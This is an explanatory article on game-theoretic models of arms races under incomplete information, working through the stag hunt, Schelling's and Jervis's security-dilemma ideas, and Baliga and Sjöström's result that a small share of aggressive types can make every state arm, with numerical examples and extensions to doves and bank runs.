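# Arms races under incomplete information: how fear of a rival's hidden intentions produces escalation

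## Why states that prefer peace might still arm

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons, each in response to what the other has built or may soon build. Some races begin because one government wants territory or dominance and arms to get it. In others, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, some historians have argued that neither government wanted war and each armed out of distrust. A government that wants peace may arm because it cannot be sure that its neighbour also wants peace, and its new weapons then give the neighbour the same worry.

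Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to check the logic of this explanation. The economists Baliga and Sjöström proved in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that under certain conditions even a tiny chance of facing an aggressor makes every government arm, including those that would much rather not. Their argument starts from a very small game.

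### Two states, two choices

Two states decide at the same time whether to arm or refrain. Their payoffs depend on three numbers. Arming costs c. A state that refrains while its rival arms loses d, the harm of having the weaker arsenal. A state that arms while its rival refrains gains µ (the Greek letter mu), the value of having the stronger one. If both refrain, each gets 0. The table shows the payoff to the state that chooses the row.

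| | Rival arms | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −c | µ − c |
| **Refrain** | −d | 0 |

An armed state loses c whatever the rival does, but it never suffers d, because it is always at least as strong as its opponent. In this example, d = 1, µ = 0.05 and c = 0.4 for both states.

| | Rival arms | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −0.4 | −0.35 |
| **Refrain** | −1 | 0 |

A state that expects its rival to arm does better by arming too, since its payoff is −0.4 rather than −1. A state that expects its rival to refrain does better by refraining, since its payoff is 0 rather than −0.35. Both arming and both refraining are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. Both states prefer the equilibrium in which neither arms, but they will both arm if each expects the other to.

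Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) applied to states. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, but will stay at his post only if he trusts the others to stay at theirs. The arming game has the same pattern whenever d > c > µ.

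How much trust does restraint need? Let p be the probability that a state attaches to its rival's arming. Refraining then yields −pd on average, and arming yields (1 − p)µ − c. Arming is at least as good when

c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

With the numbers above, a state will arm if it thinks the probability that its rival will arm is greater than p = 0.35/0.95, or about 37 per cent, and will refrain if it thinks the probability is lower. Raising d, the loss from being caught unarmed, from 1 to 10 lowers this threshold to 3.5 per cent. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main cause of the problem, and he compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an adversary had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to police its neighbours' politics in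 advance.

If µ rises to 0.6 while c and d stay the same, arming against an unarmed rival yields 0.2, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. Arming against an armed rival is still better than refraining, so arming is now a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does. Both states arm and each ends with −0.4, although both would have had 0 if neither had armed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual arming is its only equilibrium. Reassurance is useless here because a state would arm even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, whereas in a stag hunt that certainty would end the race.

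Observers cannot tell whether two states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma just from seeing them arm, and sometimes the states themselves cannot tell either. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable expense. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The writer recommended building, but left out the fourth possibility, that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the result. Without that comparison, there was no way to judge whether Britain's gain from building alone was worth the expense, and so no way to tell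 which game Britain was in.

### Diffidence, burglars and navies

The idea that fear alone can start a fight is much older than the mathematics. Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel: competition, glory and "diffidence", meaning distrust, which leads men to attack for safety. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces this list to Thucydides. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) argues that writers who describe Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma misread him, because he held that a man should seek peace as far as he has hope of getting it and turn to war only where he has none. What a man should do therefore depends on what others are doing, as in a stag hunt.

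Schelling (1958), in the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fully rational players could fall into this trap. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether a temptation to attack, too small to act on by itself, could grow through such rounds of suspicion until someone attacked. He called this supposed growth a "multiplier" effect.

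In his first model, higher-order fears (what he thinks I think he thinks) made no difference. He gave each side 1 if nobody attacked, 0 if both did, 0.5 for attacking alone and −0.5 for being the lone victim. He also gave each player a fixed chance of attacking even when he should not, whether from irrationality, by accident or because he secretly wanted to, and both players knew the size of that chance. At 20 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 against a rival who means to hold back, and attacking is worth 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 per cent. At 80 per cent the values are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. The original danger was either enough to provoke an attack directly or it provoked nobody.

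Schelling found that fear of attack could compound once he changed how his players decide. If fright makes a man more likely to fire, and each man can see the other's fright, each has more reason to be afraid. Schelling also considered calmer players who rely on a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber. A state that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it retaliates. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to demand less evidence too. He also sketched a government that decides by vote, with members who differ in how much danger it takes to alarm them. These are real mechanisms, but each adds something to the basic choice between two actions, and Schelling still had no spiral for two clear-headed players who could see each other's payoffs and had no faulty radar.

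Jervis approached the problem through foreign policy in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and the 1978 article. He used the term "security dilemma" to mean that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbours, but states often lack such purely defensive options. Between the world wars and earlier, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Jervis called it a spiral when two states respond to each other's precautions in this way.

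### What rational states should manage to do

Suppose that both states have c = 0.4, and that each knows this and knows that the other knows it. Each can then see that mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, so its only motive to arm is fear that the other will. Schelling thought it a fairly modest demand that two rational players recognise this and abstain, though he allowed that they might lose their nerve if restraint was only slightly better than a successful surprise. Baliga and Sjöström also expect rational players to settle on restraint, perhaps after talking. Either state would arm if it thought the other more than 37 per cent likely to do so, but it is hard to see why it would think that when both know the payoffs.

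States that prefer peace might arm because they misread a rival's fear. Baliga and Sjöström quote Jervis as saying that the spiral theory is right partly because "the actors do not understand it or follow its prescriptions". (They cite page 81 of his 1978 article, which begins on page 167, so the line is probably from his 1976 book.) The article includes an example of such a misreading. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new alliance. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and recalled the biblical saying about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as evidence of aggressive intent and arm further, which gives a rival that was only frightened more reason to be afraid.

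Jervis claimed only that misunderstanding makes the security dilemma much worse, not that it creates the dilemma. His 1978 article also gives reasons for fear that don't depend on anyone making a mistake: leaders change their minds, new leaders replace them, and no government can bind its successors. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay in *World Politics*, describes the article as having given the spiral a "rational foundation". But Jervis did not work out how much doubt of this kind it takes to start an arms race.

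The other explanation assumes that both governments are rational but do not know each other's payoffs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is a poor view of what the adversary has done. The arming game needs only mistrust. The price of a missile may be public, but outsiders can only guess at most of what else determines c. It depends on a leader's moral scruples and on what else the leader would like to do with the money, such as relieving poverty. Baliga and Sjöström also subtract from c any private benefit of arming, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear power or the favour of an important constituency.

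Game theorists call a privately known characteristic like this a player's type. Here the type is c, which divides governments into the three groups shown below for µ = 0.05 and d = 1. The group names come from Baliga and Sjöström's 2009 paper.

| Type | Private cost | Example | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy hawk | c below µ | 0.03 | Arms whatever it expects |
| Coordination type | c between µ and d | 0.4 | Does what it expects the rival to do |
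| Dominant-strategy dove | c above d | 1.2 | Refrains whatever it expects |

A government that does not know its rival's type must choose its best reply by considering how each possible type would behave and weighing each case by its likelihood. In a Bayesian–Nash equilibrium, each government has a plan that specifies an action for each of its possible types. Each type does as well as it can, given its beliefs about the rival's type and the plan the rival is following.

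Suppose each government has a 10 per cent chance of being a hawk with c = 0.03 and is otherwise a coordination type with c = 0.4. Each knows its own cost and the odds for the other. Hawks arm. A coordination type that expects other coordination types to refrain faces a 10 per cent risk of an armed rival. Its expected loss is 0.1 if it refrains and 0.355 if it arms, so it refrains, as the others expected. This is a Bayesian–Nash equilibrium in which usually nobody arms, though universal arming is also an equilibrium. If the chance of a hawk is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.4 from refraining and 0.37 from arming, so coordination types arm too, and universal arming is the only equilibrium.

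Uncertainty about payoffs can therefore drive two governments to arm when both would have been happy to refrain, which common knowledge of payoffs could not do. In this example, though, it takes a great deal of uncertainty. The threshold is still 37 per cent. If the chance that the rival is a hawk is lower than that, a coordination type that expects other coordination types to refrain will also refrain, which is Schelling's all-or-nothing result again. Baliga and Sjöström make the same observation about an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, in which states are either "greedy" or "security seekers": if greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. This leaves unexplained a race between two governments that each think the other almost certainly peaceful. But the example includes no government with a cost between 0.03 and 0.4, and real governments might fall anywhere in that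 gap. A government with a cost of 0.06 is not a hawk, since it would refrain if it were sure its rival would, but it would arm if it saw little more than a 1 per cent chance of its rival arming.

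## How a few aggressive types can make everyone arm

If a small chance of meeting a hawk can drive a government with a cost of 0.06 to arm, one with a cost of 0.1 has to worry about such governments as well as hawks, and may arm too. Baliga and Sjöström built their 2004 model to find out how far this can spread. They kept the arming game and its payoffs but let costs vary continuously, so no gap separates hawks from everyone else. They regarded the result as a formal version of the story of the householder and the burglar. Schelling had used a faulty warning system to make fear compound, and they replaced it with doubt about what the other side wants.

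### What the model assumes

Each government knows its own c but not its rival's. Both know d, µ and the distribution of costs, F. For any number c, F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. If F(0.2) = 0.25, for example, each government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival's cost is 0.2 or less. Costs can fall anywhere from 0 to a maximum, c̄ (read "c-bar"). Since µ is greater than 0, there is always some chance, F(µ), that a government is a dominant-strategy hawk.

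The two costs are independent, so a government cannot infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption on the grounds that much of the cost is specific to each country. For instance, a nuclear programme is far cheaper for a state that can obtain expertise and fissile material from the former Soviet Union, and its ability to do so depends on many accidents unrelated to its rival. Independence is less plausible when two states are quarrelling over an oil field whose value matters to both, and Baliga and Sjöström extended the analysis to correlated types in 2009.

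The model makes the strong assumption that the highest possible cost of arming, c̄, is below d. Even the most reluctant government would therefore rather arm than face an armed rival without weapons, so the model contains no dominant-strategy doves. Any government that is certain its rival will arm will also arm, so universal arming is always an equilibrium. The remaining question is whether there are any others.

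The two governments in the 2004 model choose once, simultaneously, and cannot talk beforehand, so neither can refrain first and let the other respond. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a game with only two types, "normal" and "bad", in which one state moves first and the other observes its choice but may misread it. If the first mover's mistrust is low and misreadings are rare, universal arming is no longer an equilibrium, because a state that refrains can expect a normal rival to notice and do the same.

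Some of the other simplifications do not make the model less general. The payoff from refraining can be the same for every type, because only the difference between arming and refraining affects the choice. If the burden of arming is a complicated increasing function of a government's character, one can call that burden c. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge one real restriction in assuming that a government's type matters equally whether or not its rival arms, so the model excludes a leader who takes pride in a new missile only when the neighbour has none.

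### The contagion, round by round

As before, a government that puts the chance of its rival's arming at p will arm if

c ≤ (1 − p)µ + pd.

The right-hand side can be written as µ + p(d − µ). It equals µ when the rival is sure to refrain and rises steadily with p, reaching d when the rival is sure to arm. Because costs are independent, every type of a given government assigns the same probability p to the rival arming, so all its types compare their costs with the same cutoff. Types with lower costs arm, and types with higher costs refrain.

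Suppose that d = 1, µ = 0.05 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Then F(c) = c/0.8, and the cutoff is 0.05 + 0.95p.

Hawks, whose costs are below 0.05, make up 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 per cent, of all possible types. So p is at least 6.25 per cent whatever the other types do, and the cutoff is at least 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0625, or about 0.109. A government with a cost between 0.05 and 0.109 would refrain if it were sure its rival would too, but the chance that the rival is a hawk is enough to make it arm. Baliga and Sjöström, who also use evenly spread costs in *The Hobbesian Trap*, call such a government an "almost dominant strategy hawk".

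With these governments included, at least 13.7 per cent of types arm. Every government can work this out and must now allow for at least a 13.7 per cent chance of an armed rival, which raises the cutoff again. The table shows the calculation through to the end.

| Round | Least chance that the rival arms | Types that arm | Share that arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | c below 0.050 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 6.25% | c below 0.109 | 13.7% |
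| 3 | 13.7% | c below 0.180 | 22.5% |
| 4 | 22.5% | c below 0.264 | 33.0% |
| 5 | 33.0% | c below 0.363 | 45.4% |
| 6 | 45.4% | c below 0.481 | 60.1% |
| 7 | 60.1% | c below 0.621 | 77.7% |
| 8 | 77.7% | c below 0.788 | 98.5% |
| 9 | 98.5% | all | 100% |

In the ninth round, even a government whose cost is 0.8 chooses to arm. These rounds are steps in reasoning that each government can work through on its own before it acts. No time passes between them, and neither government sees the other arm. Both then arm at once, each having correctly predicted that the other would.

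The spread continues until every type arms, because each round brings in more types than the one before. Raising p by one percentage point raises the cutoff by 0.0095, and 1.19 per cent of all types have costs in an interval of that width. Each new group therefore brings in another group 1.19 times as large. Schelling had looked for this multiplier effect.

Everyone still ends up arming when far fewer types are hawks at the start. If µ is 0.003125 and nothing else changes, only 0.39 per cent of types are hawks. The share that arms grows to 0.88 per cent in the next round and 1.48 per cent in the one after. Ten rounds after the start it is still only 16 per cent, but after 18 it is 100 per cent. The initial share of hawks is a sixteenth of that in the first example, but the contagion takes only a little more than twice as many rounds to reach everyone.

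If µ were zero, there would be no hawks to fear, and all types could refrain in equilibrium. Any value above zero removes that equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as a discontinuity, because the chance of a hawk can approach zero while the chance of an arms race stays at 100 per cent.

### The multiplier condition

Evenly spread costs are a special case. To see what other distributions would do, consider a government with cost c that expects every type with a lower cost to arm and nobody else. It faces an armed rival with probability F(c), so refraining would cost it F(c)d on average. Arming would cost it c, less whatever it might gain by being the only one armed. It will certainly arm, then, if F(c)d is at least c. Baliga and Sjöström say that a distribution satisfies the multiplier condition if

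F(c)d ≥ c for every c from 0 to c̄.

When this holds, fear of the types below is enough to make each type arm, all the way up.

The multiplier condition can be shown on a graph with cost along the bottom and F(c), which rises from 0 to 1, up the side. It holds if, at every possible cost, the curve of F lies on or above a straight line from the origin with slope 1/d. In the example above, F is a straight line with slope 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is steeper than the required slope of 1. If c̄ is below d, the condition holds for any even spread of costs. It also holds for any concave F, meaning one that rises steeply at first and then flattens, because low costs are then more common than high ones. A larger d makes the line flatter and the condition easier to meet, so contagion spreads more readily where being caught unarmed is disastrous.

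The condition also limits how rare hawks can be, and that limit depends on the stakes. At c = µ the condition becomes F(µ) ≥ µ/d, so the probability of a hawk must be at least the ratio of the gain from superiority to the loss from inferiority. With µ = 0.05 and d = 1, the minimum is 5 per cent. If only one state in a thousand is a hawk, the condition requires the loss from being the only one unarmed to be at least a thousand times the gain from being the only one armed. That may be realistic for a state that fears conquest and has little interest in conquering anyone.

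Summaries of the result can easily omit this condition. In the abstract of a 2001 working-paper version, Baliga and Sjöström wrote that an "arbitrarily small probability" of a hawk makes an arms race certain, and mentioned no restriction on the distribution of costs. The abstract published in 2004 begins the same claim with "We find conditions under which". In their 2024 survey, *Causes of War*, they wrote that all types will choose the aggressive action "under some assumptions".

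### Why no type can hold out

Theorem 1 in the 2004 paper, the main result about the game without communication, states that if the multiplier condition holds, then for any µ above 0 the only Bayesian–Nash equilibrium is for every type to arm. If the condition fails, then for a small enough µ there is also an equilibrium in which some types refrain.

The round-by-round calculation suggests why the condition is sufficient, but it treats the two governments alike. This leaves open whether there could be an equilibrium in which one government is cautious and the other relaxed. Baliga and Sjöström rule this out as follows, assuming µ is smaller than d (otherwise every type is a hawk and there is nothing to prove).

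1. Suppose that in some equilibrium at least one government refrains at some of its possible costs. Its rival must then sometimes refrain too, because no type refrains when it is certain to face an armed rival.
2. Each government therefore has a cutoff below c̄. Call the cutoffs k₁ and k₂, and number the governments so that k₁ is not the larger.
3. A government whose cost is exactly at its cutoff gains equally from arming and refraining. Its rival arms with probability F(k₂), so k₁ = (1 − F(k₂))µ + F(k₂)d.
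4. Since k₂ is at least k₁, F(k₂) is at least F(k₁). Putting F(k₁) in place of F(k₂) shifts weight from d to the smaller number µ, or leaves it where it was, so k₁ ≥ (1 − F(k₁))µ + F(k₁)d.
5. The term with µ in it is greater than 0. Without it, the inequality becomes k₁ > F(k₁)d.

This contradicts the multiplier condition, which requires F(c)d to be at least c at every cost c, including k₁. So no equilibrium of this kind exists, symmetric or not, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to arm.

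Now suppose that the multiplier condition fails. Define

S(c) = F(c)d + (1 − F(c))µ − c.

This is the gain from arming rather than refraining for a type with cost c that expects exactly the types below it to arm. Because the condition fails, there is some cost c′ at which F(c′)d is less than c′. If µ is small enough, the term (1 − F(c′))µ cannot make up the difference, so S(c′) is zero or negative. At the top of the range F equals 1, so S(c̄) = d − c̄ > 0. Since S is continuous, it must equal zero at some cost c* that is at least c′ and below c̄. If each government expects the other to arm when its cost is c* or less and refrain otherwise, a government with cost c* is indifferent, one with a lower cost prefers to arm, and one with a higher cost prefers to refrain. Following this rule is therefore each government's best reply to the other, which makes it an equilibrium in which the types above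 c* stay unarmed.

S is also positive at the bottom of the range, where S(0) = µ, so it must also reach zero somewhere between 0 and c′. A contagion that starts with the hawks stops at the lowest cost where S is zero.

### A distribution that stops the contagion

Suppose F(c) = (c/0.8)², with µ = 0.05 and d = 1 as before. Costs still run from 0 to 0.8, but only 6.25 per cent of governments now have costs below 0.2, compared with 25 per cent when costs were evenly spread. The curve of F is convex, starting almost flat and steepening, and it lies below the line of slope 1 for every cost between 0 and 0.64. At c = 0.4, for instance, F(c)d is only 0.25.

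Hawks are 0.39 per cent of all types here, the same share that led to universal arming when costs were evenly spread and µ was much smaller. They raise the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0537. So few governments have costs between those two values that the next round raises the cutoff only to 0.0543. It settles at about 0.0544, so about 0.5 per cent of governments arm, and even a government with a cost of 0.06 does not.

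Universal arming is still an equilibrium in this example because every cost is below d, so if each government expects the other to arm whatever its type, both will arm. A third equilibrium, with a cutoff of about 0.62 and 60 per cent of types arming, is a tipping point. If governments expect slightly less arming than this, the same round-by-round reasoning lowers the share to 0.5 per cent, and if they expect slightly more, it raises the share to 100 per cent. Failure of the multiplier condition therefore makes near-universal restraint possible, but the model does not explain why governments should expect that outcome rather than the race.

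In this example, restraint can survive only up to a limit of µ = 0.2. Above that, everyone arms even though low-cost types are scarce, because there are now enough hawks and the other types are more tempted to arm too.

In the two-type example, a government had a cost of 0.03 with probability 10 per cent and a cost of 0.4 otherwise. The chain breaks even more abruptly here, because no type has a cost slightly above the hawks' and could be frightened into arming by them. F is flat at 0.1 between the two costs, so just below 0.4 the product F(c)d is also 0.1, far short of what the multiplier condition requires.

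A cluster of similar costs has much the same effect. Suppose each government is 99 per cent sure that its rival's cost lies between 0.39 and 0.41, and has no idea where it lies if it is outside that range. Then F(0.2) is at most 0.01, and the multiplier condition fails by a wide margin. Baliga and Sjöström connect this to John Harsanyi's 1973 theorem that every Nash equilibrium of a game with known payoffs is the limit of equilibria in similar games where players are slightly and independently uncertain about each other's payoffs. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium of the stag hunt, so a little uncertainty of this sort cannot destroy it.

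The contagion requires a great deal of uncertainty, but very little of it need be about whether the rival is a hawk. In the example with evenly spread costs, a government is almost 94 per cent sure that its rival is not a hawk. But it has no idea whether the rival's cost is 0.1 or 0.7, so it can't tell how easily fear would push the rival into arming. The theorem does not imply that a slight doubt about an otherwise familiar neighbour must lead to a race.

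### What governments must believe about each other

A Bayesian–Nash equilibrium requires correct expectations, and it is not obvious where these would come from in a game that the two sides play only once. Baliga and Sjöström show that when the multiplier condition holds, the prediction does not depend on these expectations. A hawk does better by arming whatever its rival does, so one can rule out any plan in which a hawk refrains. Among the plans that remain, the types just above the hawks also do better by arming, so one can rule out more plans, and so on. This process, called the iterated elimination of dominated strategies, here leaves only the plan in which every type arms.

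*Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, a preliminary draft by Baliga and Sjöström (2007), traces this to a general property of the game. Actions are strategic complements, meaning that the more likely a rival is to arm, the more attractive arming becomes. If such a game has only one equilibrium, players can find it by elimination.

Elimination relies on considerable trust in each other's rationality instead of correct expectations. In the example, a government with a cost of 0.03 needs only to understand its own interests. One with a cost of 0.4 joins in the sixth round, and must believe that its rival is rational, that its rival believes it to be rational, and so on through five layers of belief. One with a cost close to 0.8 needs eight layers. Experiments are needed to show whether real decision-makers reason this far. But a government that stops early because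 it doubts its rival's reasoning does not necessarily have a reason to refrain from arming, since an irrational rival might arm for no good reason.

Every type would be better off if neither side armed, since it would get 0 rather than −c. In the example, the average government spends 0.4 and ends up as strong relative to its rival as before. Even a hawk with a cost of 0.03 loses. It would most like to be the only one armed, which would give it 0.02, but it ends up with −0.03 because every potential victim arms too. About 88 per cent of the time, neither government is a hawk, and the actual payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

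In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström find the same idea in Hobbes, who wrote that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, people could not tell them apart, so the most honest would still have to be suspicious and strike first. The theorem shows that this can be true even when the wicked are very few and most people are not eager to fight, provided there are enough people at every level of aggressiveness in between.

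Finally, Baliga and Sjöström stress that the distrust must be mutual. Suppose costs are evenly spread as before, with µ = 0.05, but one government's cost becomes public while the other's stays private. If the public cost is 0.4, say, the secretive government knows that its rival is not a hawk. The open government still faces a 6.25 per cent chance that the secretive one is a hawk, but at that cost the risk is too small to justify arming. The secretive government can work this out, so it has no reason to arm unless it is a hawk. Arming therefore does not spread to almost-hawks on the secretive side, because they no longer have a rival to fear.

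The same argument works whenever the open government's cost is at least 0.109, which happens 86 per cent of the time. With the smaller µ of 0.003125, it works 99 per cent of the time. Universal arming is still an equilibrium in these cases, since two governments that both expect it will both arm, but it is no longer the only possible outcome. If the open government's cost is below 0.109, fear of hawks alone will make it arm, and its rival, knowing this, will arm too. Revealing one side's intentions therefore helps only if those intentions are fairly peaceful. If it could be done credibly, it would be a way out of the trap, and Baliga and Sjöström go on to ask how much of it talk alone can achieve.

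The claim that distrust must be mutual holds only when the remaining doubt is small. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's two-type game, distrust on one side is enough if it is strong. Suppose everyone knows that state 1 is normal, but state 1 thinks state 2 is probably bad. State 1 will arm in self-defence. State 2 can foresee this, so it will arm even if it is normal and knows that state 1 is too.

A government may also believe that its rival knows its type when the rival does not. Baliga and Sjöström quote a February 1999 bulletin on India and Pakistan from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The bulletin reported that people in India often said Pakistan understood that India had no hostile designs on it, but that there was a strong sense in Pakistan that a major Indian attack could threaten the nation's survival. An Indian official who assumed that Pakistan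 knew India was not hostile would have found it hard to see Pakistani weapons as a response to fear.

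## Which coordination games unravel and which do not

The proof that every type arms uses nothing specific to weapons. Baliga and Sjöström say their arguments apply to "any model where an underlying coordination game has been augmented with incomplete information", provided the types are independent. Their second example is a bank run.

Two savers have money in the same bank. A saver who withdraws early gives up some interest, but one who stays while the other withdraws may lose much more, because the bank has to sell its assets cheaply and may be unable to repay her in full. Both do best if both stay, but each will withdraw if she expects the other to. Withdrawing corresponds to arming, the lost interest to c, and the loss from staying while the other withdraws to d. A saver with an urgent bill withdraws whatever the other does, as a hawk arms. Even if such bills are rare, a saver with almost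 no interest to lose will withdraw in case the other has one. A saver with slightly more to lose then has to worry about both kinds of saver withdrawing, and so on up the scale, so the bank can fail even when neither saver needs the money.

The comparison works well because urgent bills often arrive independently, so one saver's need for cash doesn't help predict the other's. It works less well if the savers are worried about the bank's investments, since bad news about those reaches everyone at once.

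The reasoning applies to every game of this kind, since players who take the defensive action whatever their rival does will frighten the types nearest to them. But this fear does not always lead everyone to take that action. In many coordination games it stops spreading early, and in some it never starts.

### Governments that would rather stay unarmed

The 2004 theorem assumes that even the most reluctant government would arm if it were sure its rival would. This is plausible when the alternative is conquest, but less so when inferiority means only a loss of prestige or when a government has strong moral objections to the weapon. Similarly, a bank may have savers who have no reason to join a run because their deposits are fully insured.

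Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.25 instead of from 0 to 0.8, with d = 1 and µ = 0.05 as before. Hawks are now 4 per cent of types. The 20 per cent with costs above 1 are dominant-strategy doves, which never arm. If governments with costs below k arm, the chance of meeting an armed rival is k/1.25, and a government exactly at the cutoff is indifferent when

k = 0.05 + 0.95 × k/1.25.

The solution, k = 0.208, gives the only equilibrium. About 17 per cent of types arm, roughly four times the share of hawks, and the rest refrain.

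Universal arming is no longer an equilibrium because the doves refuse to arm. A government with a cost of 0.9 would arm if it were sure its rival would, but it knows there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the rival is a dove. Arming could now make sense only at costs up to 0.81, so this government refrains. Its restraint in turn reassures governments with slightly lower costs. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) describe this as a more benign spiral that may counteract the vicious one. The table shows both spirals.

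| Round | Certain to arm | Certain to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c below 0.050 | c above 1.000 |
| 2 | c below 0.088 | c above 0.810 |
| 3 | c below 0.117 | c above 0.666 |
| 4 | c below 0.139 | c above 0.556 |
| 5 | c below 0.156 | c above 0.472 |
| 10 | c below 0.195 | c above 0.275 |
| 20 | c below 0.207 | c above 0.213 |

Each new group of arming types is 0.76 times the size of the one before it, so the groups add up to a limited total. In the example where everyone armed, each group was 1.19 times the size of the one before it.

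When costs are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum of at least d, the outcome has a simple form. If p is the share of types that arm, the cutoff is p times the maximum cost c̄. Setting this equal to µ + p(d − µ) and solving gives

p = µ/(µ + c̄ − d).

Since µ is proportional to the share of hawks and c̄ − d to the share of doves, p is the share of hawks divided by the combined share of hawks and doves. With 4 per cent hawks and 20 per cent doves, p is 4/24, or one in six.

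A few doves do little to prevent arming when hawks outnumber them. If costs run only to 1.01, doves are 1 per cent of types and hawks 5 per cent, and 83 per cent of types arm. But any number of doves removes the most striking feature of the original result, that a vanishingly small chance of a hawk still made a race certain. With costs from 0 to 1.25, reducing µ to 0.003125 leaves 0.25 per cent of types as hawks, and only 1.2 per cent arm. When costs stopped at 0.8, everyone armed at the same µ.

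The kind of failure changes too. When one type in six arms, unanswered build-ups are much more common than arms races. Exactly one government arms in 28 per cent of pairs, both arm in 3 per cent, and neither arms in 69 per cent.

A small rise in d, the harm from being the only one unarmed, can also eliminate the doves. If d rises from 1 to 1.2, governments with costs between 1 and 1.2 stop being doves, and the share of types that arm rises from 17 to 50 per cent. At d = 1.25, no doves remain and everyone arms. A new weapon that makes inferiority more dangerous can therefore turn limited arming into general arming, even if no government becomes greedier.

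### Rivals who are too much alike

Doves limit the spread of arming but still leave a single equilibrium. When governments' costs lie close together, there can be more than one. Harsanyi's 1973 theorem says that every equilibrium of a game with known payoffs survives when players have slight, independent uncertainty about each other's payoffs.

The stag hunt with c = 0.4 has a third equilibrium besides mutual arming and mutual restraint, called a mixed equilibrium. Each state arms with a probability of 36.8 per cent, which leaves the other indifferent between arming and restraint. This is an odd prediction, because an indifferent state has no reason to choose those odds over any others.

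Harsanyi's answer was that governments need not choose at random. Suppose each government's cost lies between 0.39 and 0.41, with every value equally likely, and only that government knows the exact figure. In one equilibrium, governments with costs below 0.3973 arm and the others refrain. Each government makes a definite choice, but its rival doesn't know its cost and can only assign a 36.6 per cent chance to its arming. As the range narrows around 0.4, this chance approaches the 36.8 per cent of the mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call the result purification, because small private differences replace deliberate randomising.

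Mutual arming and mutual restraint also survive as equilibria, because every type in this range is still a coordination type.

Such rivals know a great deal about one another, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. In the middle equilibrium, any cost interval of width 0.0001 contains 0.5 per cent of types. If the rival's cutoff rises by 0.0001, a government's own cutoff rises by 0.00475, or 47.5 times as much. A slight change in expectations therefore moves everyone to one choice or the other. When costs are more widely spread, few governments are close to the cutoff, so changes in expectations affect behaviour less.

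### How much spread is enough

In the 2009 paper, Baliga and Sjöström turned this observation into a general test. For independent types it says that there is only one equilibrium if the density of costs is everywhere below

1/(d − µ).

The density is the share of types per unit of cost. If the rival raises its cutoff by a small amount x, the chance that it arms rises by x times the density, so the other government's best cutoff rises by x × density × (d − µ). This response is smaller than x if the density is below the limit. The curves showing each government's best cutoff against the other's then both slope upward, but each government responds less than one for one, so the curves can cross only once.

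With d = 1 and µ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.05. The table applies this limit to five even spreads of costs. It also applies the multiplier condition from the 2004 paper, under which each type's fear of all lower-cost types is enough to make it arm.

| Range of costs | Density | Density test | Multiplier condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 1.25 | Fails | Holds | Everyone arms |
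| 0 to 0.97 | 1.03 | Holds | Holds | Everyone arms |
| 0 to 1.25 | 0.80 | Holds | Fails | One in six arms |
| 0.1 to 1.2 | 0.91 | Holds | Fails | Nobody arms |
| 0.39 to 0.41 | 50 | Fails | Fails | Three equilibria |

The multiplier condition guarantees a race, while the density test guarantees only that there is a single outcome, which may be a race, complete restraint or something in between. Neither condition is necessary for uniqueness. The example with costs from 0 to 0.8 fails the density test but still has only one equilibrium, because nothing stops the contagion from the hawks.

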